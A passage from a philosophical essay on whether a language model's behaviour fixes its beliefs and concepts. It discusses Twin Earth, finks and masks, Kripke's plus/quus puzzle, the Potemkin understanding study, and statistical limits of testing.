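The same could happen with language models. If developers on Twin Earth trained a model on text that matched ours letter for letter, they could end up with exactly our model's weights and policy. According to externalists, the two models' beliefs might still be about different liquids.

Adding the present surroundings to the formula would not be enough. Suppose somebody teleports Wayne to Twin Earth in his sleep. When he wakes he is surrounded by twater, but his belief that he learned to swim in water still seems to be about the liquid on Earth. We therefore need to include his history:

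Bel(p) = f(π, h, p)

Here h stands for the system's past and present surroundings. Schwitzgebel gets a similar result by describing the dispositions themselves more broadly. On this description, only Wayne is disposed to treat a sample of water as the same stuff he drank as a child, so the two men's dispositions differ.

So if we accept the externalist judgement, Twin Earth refutes the formula that uses the policy alone, but it still allows a definition that uses behaviour and history together. An example from Schwitzgebel gives some reason to doubt that judgement. He imagines that Wayne and Dwayne are engineers working on water treatment when somebody swaps them. Wayne's colleagues needn't worry that Dwayne can't take over, because for their purposes his opinions about water treatment are the same as Wayne's.

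Donald Davidson's Swampman thought experiment suggests the opposite answer. Lightning strikes a swamp and, by chance, produces an exact duplicate of a philosopher. The duplicate has no history of contact with anything, so a strict externalist may have to say it has no beliefs about Paris. Schwitzgebel, in *The Fundamental Argument for Dispositionalism about Belief* (2023), thinks that if the duplicate has all the usual dispositions, we should say it believes what they indicate.

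### Propositions that are true in the same worlds

A clerk knows that there are 1,763 bottles in a warehouse. She hasn't noticed that 1,763 is 41 × 43, so when her manager asks whether the bottles will exactly fill 41 crates of 43, she doesn't know. She seems to believe that there are 1,763 bottles without believing that there are 41 × 43 bottles.

Stalnaker's definition ties a belief to the actions that would satisfy the believer's desires if the belief were true. It cannot distinguish the belief that the warehouse holds 1,763 bottles from the belief that it holds 41 × 43, because both are true in exactly the same possible situations. Any action that would satisfy the clerk's desires if one belief were true would also satisfy them if the other were.

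Speaks (2007), in *Stalnaker's theory of belief ascriptions*, traces the trouble to the idea that a proposition is just a set of possible worlds, namely those in which it is true. It leads to a surprising result in three steps:

1. If Q follows necessarily from P, then P is true in exactly the same worlds as "P and Q".
2. So anyone who believes P believes "P and Q", because these are the same proposition.
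3. Anyone who believes "P and Q" believes Q.

It follows that we already believe every necessary consequence of each thing we believe. The clerk would learn nothing by doing the sum, and neither would a mathematician by proving a theorem. This is especially awkward for Stalnaker because, in *The Problem of Deduction*, he wants to explain inquiry by the same pattern of belief and desire that explains the unreflective behaviour of dogs and children.

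Stalnaker's best-known response is that people in the clerk's position are ignorant about words. On this view, the clerk does not know that "41 × 43" names the same number as "1,763". This would explain why she fails a quiz, but it seems a less natural explanation of why she doesn't know how many crates to fetch.

The case is not an example of two systems with the same policy and different beliefs, because a clerk who had done the sum would answer the manager differently and order exactly 41 crates. Stalnaker's definition leaves out this difference. A definition that also covers which questions someone can answer and which conclusions they are ready to draw can separate the two beliefs. Such a definition is easy to apply to a language model, since nearly everything the model does involves particular words.

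### Paralysis, finks and masks

Someone who is completely paralysed can believe that a nurse has left the window open. One way to allow for this is to define mental states by capacities. Block writes a disposition and a capacity roughly as follows:

- disposition: if input i occurs, the system produces output o
- capacity: if the system is in internal state s and input i occurs, it produces output o

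The state s might include working muscles and a wish to respond. This is a reasonable way to define intelligence, because a clever person who is paralysed or unwilling to talk still has the capacity to talk sensibly. It doesn't work for particular beliefs. Tomas thinks the king is genuine, but he has the capacity to call the king an impostor and would if he wanted to badly enough. When we define belief by behaviour, we can imagine that a paralysed patient's muscles work, but we can't change the patient's desires at will.

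Galen Strawson's "weather watchers" are a harder case. They have beliefs and desires about the weather but are by nature unable to act on them. They have no damaged muscles that we could imagine repaired, and what they would do with bodies like ours depends on how we imagine their minds being connected to those bodies. Schwitzgebel can say that they count as believing it will rain because they have the right thoughts and experiences, and that their inability to act excuses the missing behaviour. If weather watchers are possible, purely behavioural definitions of belief are wrong about them.

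Other difficulties concern dispositions in general. On a simple analysis, a thing has a disposition if it would respond in a particular way when a triggering condition occurred. In 1994 C. B. Martin described a counterexample called an electro-fink. This device is connected to a dead wire and makes the wire live whenever a conductor touches it. The wire is dead before contact, even though current would flow if a conductor touched it. Run in reverse, the device makes a live wire go dead on contact. Philosophers use "fink" for anything that adds or removes a disposition just when its triggering condition occurs.

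The household assistant can behave like Martin's wire. Suppose it has not looked in the fridge today and does not yet believe that there is beer. If the owner asked whether there was any, it would check the camera and say yes. This is a problem only if we define the belief by the answer to that one question. If the camera failed before the owner asked, an assistant that had already looked would still say yes, while one that hadn't would say that it didn't know.

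A mask leaves the disposition in place but stops it from showing, as packing material does with a fragile glass. One kind of mask for a language model is an output filter, a separate program that replaces certain responses with a refusal. If π is the model's policy, the policy of the filtered system is

π′(r | c) = π(r | c) if the filter allows r, and 0 if it blocks r

except that the refusal message also receives the total probability of all the blocked responses.

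Suppose one model gives a probability of 0.97 to answers that name 350°F as the temperature for a cake, and another, like those that Slocum and colleagues trained, gives 0.97 to answers that name 450°F. Both models' responses pass through a filter that replaces any mention of a temperature or command to an oven with a refusal. If the models differ only in which blocked responses they favour, the two filtered systems refuse with the same probability and have the same policy in every context. We may still want to say that one model believes the right temperature and the other the wrong one.

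A behaviourist can reply that the beliefs belong to the models, whose own policies differ. This works when the filter is separate software that somebody could switch off. But developers can also train the refusal into a model's weights, and each model then has only one policy to examine. If some unusual prompt gets past the training, the models' policies will differ on that prompt. If no prompt does, a purely behavioural definition implies that the models believe the same things about cakes.

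In 1997 David Lewis proposed to repair the simple analysis by referring to the internal property that would cause the response if the object kept it for long enough. This works for finks, which remove that property, but not for packing material, which leaves the glass unchanged. A definition in terms of behaviour alone cannot use the repair, because the repair refers to an internal property.

### Do beliefs cause our dispositions?

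Moore and Botterill think that belief is this inner cause. They agree that dispositions are evidence of beliefs, but only because beliefs help to cause them. Like Chisholm, they stress that what people do also depends on their other mental states. For example, Socrates believed that his cup held enough hemlock to kill him, and he drank it. The belief that Napoleon died on St Helena disposes most people only to say so if they are asked and want to be helpful.

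On this view, believers have the same information but use it differently because their desires and other beliefs differ. Moore and Botterill compare defining a belief by its typical effects to defining the distance between two places by how long the journey takes by various means of transport. The distance helps explain the journey times, so it cannot be the same thing as those times.

Much of this is an objection only to giving each belief its own list of typical dispositions. Schwitzgebel defends such lists with the example of someone who finds plaid dungarees hideous. That person will normally refuse to wear them but might put them on to repel a suitor, and Schwitzgebel counts this readiness as part of the belief. Moore and Botterill reply that such lists would be endless and that most beliefs have no recognisable stereotype. Owens (2014) avoids the lists by saying that talk about the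 mind describes a person's dispositional profile as a whole. An interpretationist, who also assigns all of someone's beliefs and desires together, can accept everything Moore and Botterill say about Socrates.

Schwitzgebel notes that we can say a glass broke because it was fragile, even if fragility is only a disposition to break. In the same way, Joe's belief could explain a trip to the fridge. But a disposition cannot explain why someone has that disposition, so if Moore and Botterill are right that beliefs cause the whole pattern, belief must be something other than that pattern. A dispositionalist will say that the brain causes the pattern and the belief is the pattern. The argument from causes therefore succeeds only if we already have reason to identify belief with the underlying state.

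Moore and Botterill argue that inner states allow better explanations of mixed cases. You may be unable to recall that an old friend's name was Konstantin but still pick it out from a list. Ben, who read yesterday that a bridge was closed, drives towards it this morning out of habit. Schwitzgebel would describe both cases as partial matches to a stereotype. Moore and Botterill say that in the first case the information is stored but hard to reach, whereas in the second a habit or an older belief is guiding Ben's behaviour. Their account improves our understanding, but the cases also differ in behaviour. A list of names would help you, and Ben would turn round once he was fully awake. Someone who knew how each person would behave in every situation could probably tell the cases apart.

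### A believer made of balsa wood

Schwitzgebel thinks a system's internal makeup matters to belief only because it supports the dispositional profile. He points out that, for a behaviourist or an interpretationist, a being made of solid balsa wood would find plaid dungarees hideous if it always acted exactly like a person who did. His own account would also require the being to have the right thoughts and experiences, but it would not matter that they occurred in wood.

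Schwitzgebel imagines an alien called Breana, who tells us that microbes live beneath the ice of Europa, one of Jupiter's moons. She pictures slime under the ice, concludes that Earth is not the only planet or moon with life, and would be surprised to learn that she was wrong. She has none of the structured internal representations that a representationalist requires for belief, but he thinks we would and should say that she believes microbes live there.

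A representationalist might answer that anyone who thinks and acts like Breana must have such representations. Schwitzgebel replies that if this is true by definition, the dispositions alone make it true that Breana believes something, and having a representation is just having the dispositions. This reply is too quick, because two things could always occur together even if only one of them made it true that she believes something. When a reader raised this possibility, Schwitzgebel agreed there was room for such an argument.

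Another reply is that we might change our minds about Breana once we knew more, just as people stopped counting whales as fish when they learned more about them. Schwitzgebel answers that we still use "fruit" and "butterfly" in ways that don't match biologists' categories, and that with belief we mainly care about what people will do, feel and conclude. In *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!* (2023), he adds that representationalists have trouble saying which representations a person has stored. If you believe there are six bottles in the fridge, you also believe there are fewer than seven, fewer than eight and so on, and it isn't clear how many of these beliefs your brain has to record.

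Breana's story is good support for a definition of belief that includes reasoning and experience. It is much weaker support for one based on outward behaviour, because in the story she also pictures the slime and draws conclusions. If we replace her with a lookup table that produces the same remarks, many people will no longer want to say that it believes anything.

### Which definitions survive

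The table below compares definitions in terms of outward behaviour alone with richer ones, like Schwitzgebel's, that add private reasoning and experience.

| Case | Outward behaviour alone | With reasoning and experience |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | Defeated, if the machine has no beliefs | Survives, if the machine neither reasons nor feels |
| Ines, the total concealer | Defeated, if nothing could make her speak | Survives |
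| Twin Earth | Defeated, unless the definition includes history | The same |
| The clerk's bottles | Only definitions like Stalnaker's fail | Survives |
| Weather watchers | Defeated, if they are possible | Survives |
| Finks | Survives, if the definition uses the whole profile | Survives |
| Masks that nothing removes | Defeated, if the hidden difference is one of belief | Survives if the difference shows in reasoning or experience |
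| Beliefs as causes | Defeated only if belief is the underlying state | The same |

The conclusions about the lookup table and Twin Earth depend most on disputed intuitions. An interpretationist can accept that the table has beliefs, and people's views about Wayne and Dwayne seem to change with the reason for asking. The case of Ines is harder to dismiss, since most of us have hidden a belief and can imagine hiding it more thoroughly.

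The richer definitions do better because they count facts that a policy leaves out. Those facts are familiar in people, but it is unclear what they would be in a language model. The two cake models are the most practical example because a developer could build them today. If training has hidden their difference in every context, a dispositionalist who thinks they still disagree about 350°F has to say what kind of reasoning or experience the disagreement consists in.

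## Does correct use of a concept show which concept a system has?

Karl's answers about real animals could not show whether *Pferd* meant "horse" or "horse or unicorn", so Carnap proposed asking him about imaginary animals too. In 1982 the philosopher Saul Kripke, drawing on Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work, published an argument that no amount of questioning would be enough to show what someone means by a word. He illustrated it with an addition problem.

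### Plus and quus

Suppose that Nora has never added a number larger than 56. A teacher asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic tells her that, if she wants to go on using "plus" as she always has, she should have answered 5. Perhaps, he suggests, she has always used the word for a different function, quus:

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

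Nora's past answers don't refute the sceptic. She once said that 56 + 56 is 112, which is right for both addition and quus, as are all her other past answers. Everyone has a largest number they have added, so he could make up a version of quus for any of us.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* distinguishes two ways in which 125 can be the correct answer. It is correct in arithmetic because it is the sum of 68 and 57, and the sceptic agrees with this. But it correctly answers Nora's question only if her plus sign stands for addition, which the sceptic doubts.

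Kripke called the suggestion that anyone means quus "absolutely wild", but he thought that if it is false, some fact must make it false. The sceptic lets Nora look for this fact with a perfect memory and complete knowledge of her own mind and behaviour. If she still can't find it, he concludes that it does not exist.

Nora might say that the rule she learned for adding two numbers was to count out a heap of marbles for each, push the heaps together and count the result. The sceptic will ask what she meant by "count". Perhaps she meant a procedure that matches ordinary counting for small heaps but gives 5 whenever one of the combined heaps had 57 or more marbles. She could explain "count" in other words, but he can ask what she meant by those words too.

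The puzzle also arises for words that have nothing to do with numbers. Kripke gives the example of "tabair", which applies to tables everywhere except under the Eiffel Tower, where it applies to chairs. Someone who has never used the word "table" under the Eiffel Tower might have meant tabair by it. *The Rule-Following Considerations* (Boghossian, 1989) argues that the puzzle applies equally to thought. If Nora's brain contains a symbol that she uses whenever she thinks about addition, we can ask what makes that symbol stand for addition and not for quus.

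### Three objections to an appeal to dispositions

The obvious reply is that Nora would have said 125 if someone had asked her for 68 + 57 last week. On a simple dispositional theory, to mean addition by "plus" is to be disposed to answer with the sum. Carnap also defined intension in terms of dispositions. Kripke made three objections to the simple dispositional theory.

One problem is that Nora's dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so long that she would die before anyone finished reading them out, so she has no disposition to add them. The sceptic can redefine quus so that it differs from addition only for those numbers. All her dispositions to add then fit both functions.

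People are also disposed to make mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) describes Smith, who always forgets to carry and so answers 28 when asked for 19 + 19. Smith seems to mean addition and to be bad at it. But if what she is disposed to say fixes what she means, then she means a different function, one that gives 28 for 19 and 19, and her answer is correct. On this theory, no one could consistently get something wrong.

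Kripke's remaining objection is that meaning is normative. If Nora means addition, she ought to answer 125, whether or not she will, but a disposition concerns only what she will say. Some philosophers conclude that meaning places people under a kind of obligation, and others deny this. On Boghossian's more modest reading, the point is just that meaningful words have conditions of correct use. If "green" means green, it applies correctly only to green things. A theory of meaning should therefore let us work out which uses are correct, and it is hard to see how we could do this from a list of dispositions that includes mistakes. On this reading, the normative objection raises much the same problem as Smith's case, which is how to tell right answers from wrong ones.

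### Idealised speakers and simple functions

Simon Blackburn answered the first objection by arguing that even ordinary dispositions have no limit. A glass on Earth is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri, although nobody could get it there before it decayed. Likewise, Nora might be disposed to give the sum of two enormous numbers, although she will never have the chance.

In 2015 Boghossian argued that the two cases differ. We can imagine the same glass on Alpha Centauri with its physical properties unchanged. To imagine Nora adding the enormous numbers, we might have to give her a brain the size of the universe. With a brain like that she would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but this doesn't show she now has the potential to be world champion.

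The idealisation also seems to assume what it is meant to explain. Jackman points out in *Answering Kripke's Skeptic* that some ways of enlarging her brain might cause her to calculate in a nonstandard way. We could consider only enlargements that kept her adding correctly, but to pick those out we would already need to know that she meant addition.

Jared Warren (2020) tried to deal with mistakes by looking at what people do in normal conditions. On his proposal, Nora means addition if she gives the sum in the overwhelming majority of cases when she is sober, rested and clear-headed, and if the proportion of other answers shrinks towards zero as she answers more questions. This correctly counts an occasional wrong answer as a mistake. It works less well for Smith, who forgets to carry even when he is rested. The Stanford Encyclopedia raises a more general problem. Someone who meant a function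 like quus and kept getting it wrong could also give the sum nearly every time in these conditions. To rule this out, we seem to have to say that conditions are normal only if the speaker means addition.

David Lewis thought that Nora means addition rather than quaddition because addition is a more natural thing to mean. Adding is going on in the same way when the numbers get big, and nothing in Nora amounts to an intention to do something different at 57. In Lewis's words, "quadding is worse by a disjunction". He thought that naturalness helps determine what she means, as well as helping us guess it. On his view, part of what makes it true that she means addition is that addition is the most natural function that fits her use of the word.

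One objection is that Nora just knows what she means, without comparing how simple various theories about her are. This objection seems weak, because the fact that makes a claim true need not be the evidence people use to judge it. People recognised water for thousands of years without knowing about hydrogen. The objection is weaker still when the question is about a language model, since an outside observer has to infer what the model means anyway.

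Boghossian's doubt about naturalness is more serious. Lewis needed the notion for physical properties such as electric charge, and it isn't obvious that any single notion of naturalness covers both charge and mathematical functions. Comparing the lengths of the definitions of plus and quus is an alternative, but the result depends on the language. Quus needs an extra clause in ours, but plus would need the longer definition in a language that had a basic word for quus and none for plus. The appeal to simplicity therefore depends on a prior choice of which notions count as basic, and Nora's behaviour doesn't determine that choice, even though most of us would make the same one.

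Boghossian concluded in 1989 that there are facts about meaning and that we can't explain them in other terms. Kripke had already called this kind of answer desperate because it leaves the nature of those facts a mystery. In 2015 Boghossian went further and argued from finitude that, if our meanings are determinate, they cannot depend entirely on facts of other kinds. If so, two systems could match in all their behaviour and all their physical parts and still have different concepts, which is a lot to accept for the sake of certainty about sums that nobody could ever do.

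### Judging each answer by the rest

Jackman accepts Kripke's objections to the simple dispositional theory but thinks dispositions can answer the sceptic. Kripke considered a theory that matches each word with a particular set of dispositions. Jackman instead interprets all of someone's words together, as Davidson does. On this view, every disposition helps determine what the person means, though any of them can lead the person to misuse a word.

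This gives an account of mistakes. Suppose Nora calls a distant raccoon a "cat" at dusk. She would call it a raccoon if she saw it close up in good light, and she would deny that cats turn into raccoons when people walk towards them. Her remark is a mistake because it conflicts with these more firmly established dispositions. If the sceptic says her disposition to answer 125 was a mistake, he has to find something else in her use of "plus" that it conflicts with. Jackman thinks he would find nothing. If he did find something, he would only have shown that Nora, surprisingly, meant quus, and there would still be a fact about what she meant.

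Jackman also thinks that Nora's dispositions reach further than Kripke allowed. If she adds 1 to a number that ends in 7, she changes the 7 to an 8 and ignores the other digits, however many there are. If she sees two enormous numbers in a column with the answer 5 underneath, she will say there is a mistake without reading either number to the end. These dispositions rule out a version of quus that gives 5 for numbers too long to read, but not one that differs from the true sum by a single digit somewhere in the middle. Jackman admits this and calls his reply "only a start". But he points out that we happily accept that our use of "red" leaves some shades undecided, and that finding "plus" undecided where nobody can give an example is much less shocking than finding it undecided at 57.

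Guardo (2023), in *A Dilemma for Dispositional Answers to Kripkenstein's Challenge*, argues that the puzzle would remain even if people had already answered every possible addition problem, so it doesn't depend on large numbers or new cases. He defines a function, grus, for which x grus y equalled x plus y in the past but always equals 5 now. All the answers people had given would fit grus as well as they fit plus, so a sceptic could challenge the answer 112 for 56 + 56 although everyone has always given it. Guardo concludes that dispositions to answer sums cannot solve the puzzle unless we build the passage of time into them in a way that assumes the sceptic is wrong.

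Jackman's approach suggests a reply. Nora would be astonished to hear that sums change with the date, and if her calculator began giving 5 this morning, she would take it to be repaired. To keep claiming that she means grus, the sceptic also has to reinterpret what she says about dates, calculators and repairs. He can do this without contradicting himself, but each step adds another exception that nothing in her behaviour calls for.

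This seems to be the best answer to Kripke, though it uses a standard that favours interpretations without needless exceptions. The formula Bel(p) = f(π, p) allows such a standard, because f can include a rule for choosing among interpretations that fit the policy. An interpretationist can then say that the whole policy determines which concept a system has, at least for ordinary sums. The policy doesn't determine this without the rule, so a critic who rejects the rule will not accept the conclusion.

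### A language model's plus sign

Nobody can list everything Nora would say, but a language model's weights and its rule for drawing tokens fix its entire policy, so its developers can calculate the probability of any answer to any sum that fits in its context. This might seem to make Kripke's puzzle easier.

It helps a little with finitude, since the limit is now a definite number of tokens instead of a human lifetime. Beyond that limit, the same difficulty remains. We could ask what the model would do with a longer context, but engineers could lengthen the context in several ways, and some of these might damage the model's arithmetic. The same problem arises in choosing how to enlarge Nora's brain. Jackman's point also applies here, since a model can output the general statement that if a number ends in 7, the next one ends in 8, which covers even numbers too long to type.

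Mistakes are as hard to identify as before. Suppose that a model without a calculator adds correctly up to fifteen digits and drops a carry whenever the numbers are longer. It may have the concept of addition and be bad at long sums, or it may have the concept of a function that agrees with addition up to fifteen digits and then ignores a carry. The policy gives the probability of each answer but doesn't mark any of them as an error. Kripke argued that nothing in an adding machine as a physical object settles when it is malfunctioning. That depends on what its designer meant it to do. The designers of a language model began by training it to predict text that includes some wrong sums, so by that standard the model succeeds when it reproduces a common mistake.

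We can still use Jackman's test. If the model works through a long sum column by column, finds the missing carry and withdraws its first answer, we can call that answer a slip in light of the rest of its behaviour. If it would just as readily withdraw a correct answer when a user objected, its apology tells us little about what it means by "plus". An investigator who knew the whole policy could check for both patterns, but would still have to decide how much weight to give each response, because a complete table of probabilities doesn't include those weights.

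In practice, investigators know only a small part of the policy. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) uses quus to argue that identifying meaning with use may explain why a model uses a word correctly in contexts like those it was trained on, but doesn't by itself give us a reason to think the word keeps its meaning in very different contexts.

Kripke's own solution was to stop looking for a fact about Nora alone. He said that other speakers may treat her as meaning addition if her answers agree with theirs often enough, especially for easy sums, and if her wrong answers are not often bizarre. For 68 + 57, the answer 115 would be an ordinary mistake, since anyone can forget to carry, but 5 would be bizarre. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) similarly argues that a machine can produce the right sequence of numbers without following the rule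 of addition, because following a rule requires being part of a practice in which others can correct you and ask for your reasons. Users do correct chatbots and ask them for reasons, so a supporter of this view has to explain why that is not enough. Appealing to a community also doesn't remove the puzzle about facts, because a community's answers are finite too and fit many functions.

Teachers regularly rely on the point Kripke makes about bizarre mistakes. They take a few correct answers as evidence that a pupil can add because pupils who can't add make familiar mistakes.

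### What an exam assumes

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, formalize this idea. Let X be the set of all strings of text relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples of it. An interpretation of the concept is a function f that gives each string in X the value 1 if it counts as valid and 0 if it does not. One interpretation, f*, is correct. The set F_h contains all the interpretations people might have, including misunderstandings.

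Nobody can check whether f(x) = f*(x) for every string, but an examiner may not need to. A keystone is a smallest possible set of questions S that only someone with the correct interpretation could get entirely right:

if f is in F_h, and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

For example, suppose that a haiku is any poem with lines of five, seven and five syllables, and that people misunderstand this in just two ways. Some think the middle line has eight syllables, and others think any three-line poem is a haiku. The last row of the table gives an interpretation that no person would have.

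| Interpretation of "haiku" | 5-8-5 poem about rain | 5-7-5 poem about rain | 5-7-5 poem about Paris |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-7-5 (correct) | No | Yes | Yes |
| 5-8-5 | Yes | No | No |
| Any three lines | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 5-7-5, unless the poem names a city | No | Yes | No |

An examiner can test whether a person understands what a haiku is by asking only whether the 5-8-5 poem is one. A person with either of the human misunderstandings would say yes, so a person who says no has the right concept. This single question is therefore a keystone. A model with the interpretation in the last row would also say no and pass the test, but it would wrongly reject a valid haiku about Paris.

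Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages Potemkin supposedly built to impress visitors. A model has it if f agrees with f* on a keystone but differs elsewhere, and each string on which they differ is a potemkin. Keystones are valid tests for models if F_l, the set of interpretations that models might have, equals F_h, meaning that models can misunderstand a concept only in the ways people do. They would also be valid if models had misunderstandings of their own, as long as each one led to at least one wrong answer on the keystone.

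Quus is an example of this failure. Let X contain equations such as "20 + 30 = 50" and "68 + 57 = 125". A school test on sums of numbers below 57 may be a keystone for children, because a child who gets them all right has learned to carry and will add larger numbers in the same way. A system that meant quus would also get full marks, but it would reject "68 + 57 = 125" and accept "68 + 57 = 5". The test works for children only because quus isn't in F_h.

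Mancoridis and colleagues assume that a person or a model has some interpretation f and ask whether a few questions can show which one it is, whereas Kripke asks what makes it true that someone has one interpretation and not another. An examiner can ignore Kripke's question when testing children, since all the children we know of extend concepts to new cases in much the same way, but whether models do is an empirical question.

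### Seven models and thirty-two concepts

Mancoridis and colleagues looked for potemkins in seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. They used 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, such as slant rhyme, strict dominance and the sunk cost fallacy. They used a definition as the keystone, reasoning that we trust someone who can clearly define a haiku to know what one is. Of the models' 224 definitions, 94.2% were correct.

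They then asked the models to use the concepts they had defined correctly. In classification, a model had to say whether an item was a true example of the concept. The items included poems from recent competitions, games written by economics PhD students, and posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Behavioural scientists had labelled the Reddit posts for biases. In generation, a model had to produce an example that met certain conditions. In editing, it had to change something so that it became an example or stopped being one, for instance by filling in the missing part of a haiku. GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, but when asked to complete a poem of that kind, it supplied a word that didn't rhyme. It recognised that the words didn't rhyme when asked about the result.

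The average failure rates, or "potemkin rates", were 0.55 for classification, 0.40 for generation and 0.40 for editing. Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate for classification so that random yes-or-no guessing, which would be wrong half the time, would score 1. A rate of 0.55 therefore means that the models classified about 27.5% of the examples wrongly. The researchers did not double the other two rates, so the models failed about 40% of the time at generating and editing. Classification had the lowest proportion of wrong answers, even though its potemkin rate was the highest.

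A LessWrong post, *Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, criticizes the doubling for inflating the numbers and making the tables confusing. The scaling is reasonable for comparing a model with guessing, but it is easy to misread. Even without the doubling, we would have little confidence that someone understood a concept if they could define it but misjudged more than a quarter of the examples.

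A more serious problem is that the study did not measure how people do on the same tasks. By definition, a person who passes a keystone has the right concept, so people can't have potemkin understanding. But this doesn't show that asking for a definition is a keystone. Many students can recite the definition of strict dominance and then fail to find a strictly dominant strategy in a table of payoffs. If people who define the sunk cost fallacy correctly also misjudge a quarter of the Reddit posts, then asking for the definition is not a keystone, and the models' errors would not show that they misunderstand in ways people don't. Mancoridis and colleagues reply with examples of failures that no person who understood the concept would make. These are good evidence that some of the models' errors are strange, but they don't show how many are.

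Mancoridis and colleagues also tried stricter keystones, which required several correct classifications as well as a definition. They found that these improved the results only modestly. But their test for understanding a concept was demanding, because the model then had to get ten further questions right. A model that was right 90% of the time, with independent errors, would do so only about 35% of the time.

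Some of the tasks test skill as well as understanding. A person can know exactly what a Shakespearean sonnet is but be unable to write one. As in Smith's problem with carrying, a wrong answer may come from the wrong concept or from poor application of the right one, and the failure rate includes both kinds of error.

Another experiment helps to distinguish a consistent misunderstanding from confusion. The researchers asked each model for an example of a concept, or for something that was not an example, and then asked the same model in a separate conversation whether it was one. A model that consistently took haikus to have an eight-syllable middle line would approve its own faulty haikus, while a model with no settled interpretation would often disagree with itself. GPT-4o disagreed with itself about 32% of the time, compared with about 1.5% for o3-mini and 2% for DeepSeek-R1 (raw rates,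 half the published scores). DeepSeek-R1 still failed about half of the editing tasks. Its errors therefore look less like confusion than GPT-4o's do, although they could just as easily come from poor editing as from a deviant concept. The LessWrong post describes this measure of incoherence as more interesting than the main one and raises the question of whether it falls in larger models.

It is unclear what f would be for a system that often contradicts itself about a concept. The framework gives each string a single value, but a policy can make a model accept a poem in one conversation and reject it in the next. Such a model may have no single interpretation of the concept, correct or deviant, for an exam to reveal.

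### Newer models

The models in that study date from 2024 and early 2025, and the best models of late 2026 are far more capable. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four, with an original and three variants that need the same skill. Each model answered every question six times.

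The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also calculated how often a model would get a whole family right if it had to answer each of the four questions correctly four times in a row. The same five models averaged 85.8% on this measure, ranging from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Occasional errors lower this score much more than the single-try score. If a model is right on five of its six tries at a question, its single-try score is 83%, but four tries picked at random from the six will all be right only a third of the time.

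We can't compare these figures directly with the earlier ones to measure how far potemkins have declined, because the questions don't require models to define a concept and then apply it, and because Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one older model had got wrong. But the pattern of errors is still evidence about whether models misunderstand concepts as people do. Someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables will go wrong on one poem after another. By contrast, when one of the twelve best models failed any question in a family, it usually failed only one of the four and got the other three right on all six tries. Different models often failed the same question. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models got the same question wrong at least once. That question produced 78 wrong answers in 108 tries, while the other three together produced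 only 11.

Although we would expect isolated failures among correct answers from a system with a concept like quus, most of these failures probably have a more ordinary explanation. About 73% of the wrong answers came from errors in visual perception, such as miscounting keys that partly hide one another, which don't suggest a faulty concept of number. About 8% came from answering a familiar version of a question instead of the one asked, such as giving the standard solution to a riddle whose key condition had been changed. Those errors are more worrying, because a model that makes them can seem to understand a riddle if it is tested only on the familiar version.

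People and models also tended to do badly on different kinds of question. Across 19 kinds, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. People did worst at logical deduction, which the models nearly always got right. Counting objects and reading text in pictures were easy for people but among the models' worst tasks. Selecting questions that a model had got wrong may exaggerate this difference. Even so, it is a reason not to assume that an exam designed around human weaknesses will reveal a model's weaknesses.

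The people in the study also made mistakes. They answered 90.8% of the original questions in the final set correctly, which is lower than the best models' scores on the full set. One candidate question asked about an event that never happened, and three out of four people answered with the name of a real treaty. We wouldn't conclude that they didn't know what a treaty was, because we can easily imagine other questions about treaties that they would get right, whereas we would have to ask a model those questions.

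## What can a finite set of tests show about untested contexts?

Nobody could ask a model every question. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, or 10⁵, the number of possible prompts exactly 1,000 tokens long is

(10⁵)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰⁰

Tests can cover only a tiny fraction of the prompts a model could receive. There are about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens, a length of less than two pages of English. Even if only one in 10⁴⁰⁰⁰ made sense, there would be 10¹⁰⁰⁰ sensible prompts. A laboratory that had run a million tests a second since the Big Bang would have run about 4 × 10²³ tests.

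### What a clean sample shows

These numbers matter less than one might expect, because the accuracy of a random sample hardly depends on the size of the population. A poll of 1,000 randomly chosen voters is about as accurate for a country of 300 million people as for a city of 300,000.

Suppose the camera shows our household assistant some beer in the fridge, and we want to know how often it then acts as though there were none. Call each such response an exception, leaving out excused ones, such as a denial that the owner has asked for. Let D(c) be the probability of drawing context c when we choose a test at random, perhaps from a year of conversations with owners. The exception rate ε is then

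ε = Σ D(c) × (probability that the response to c is an exception)

where the sum runs over all contexts. If the tests are independent, the probability that n of them all come out clean is (1 − ε)ⁿ. We can ask how high ε could be while still leaving a 5% chance of a clean result. Setting (1 − ε)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives

ε = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the 95% upper bound on the exception rate. After 1,000 clean tests it is 0.3%. If the true rate were higher than that, fewer than one in twenty such samples would have come out clean.

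The true rate may be zero. But if owners have a million of these conversations a day, a rate of 0.3% would mean 3,000 exceptions daily. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million clean tests.

A failure rate of 0.3% could mean that the assistant has a 0.3% chance of going wrong in every context, or that it always goes wrong in 0.3% of contexts. Testers have to try the same context repeatedly to tell which is true.

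The bound also depends on the tests being independent. Making 1,000 tests by rewording ten conversations may provide little more information than ten tests would, and ten clean tests leave an upper bound of 26%.

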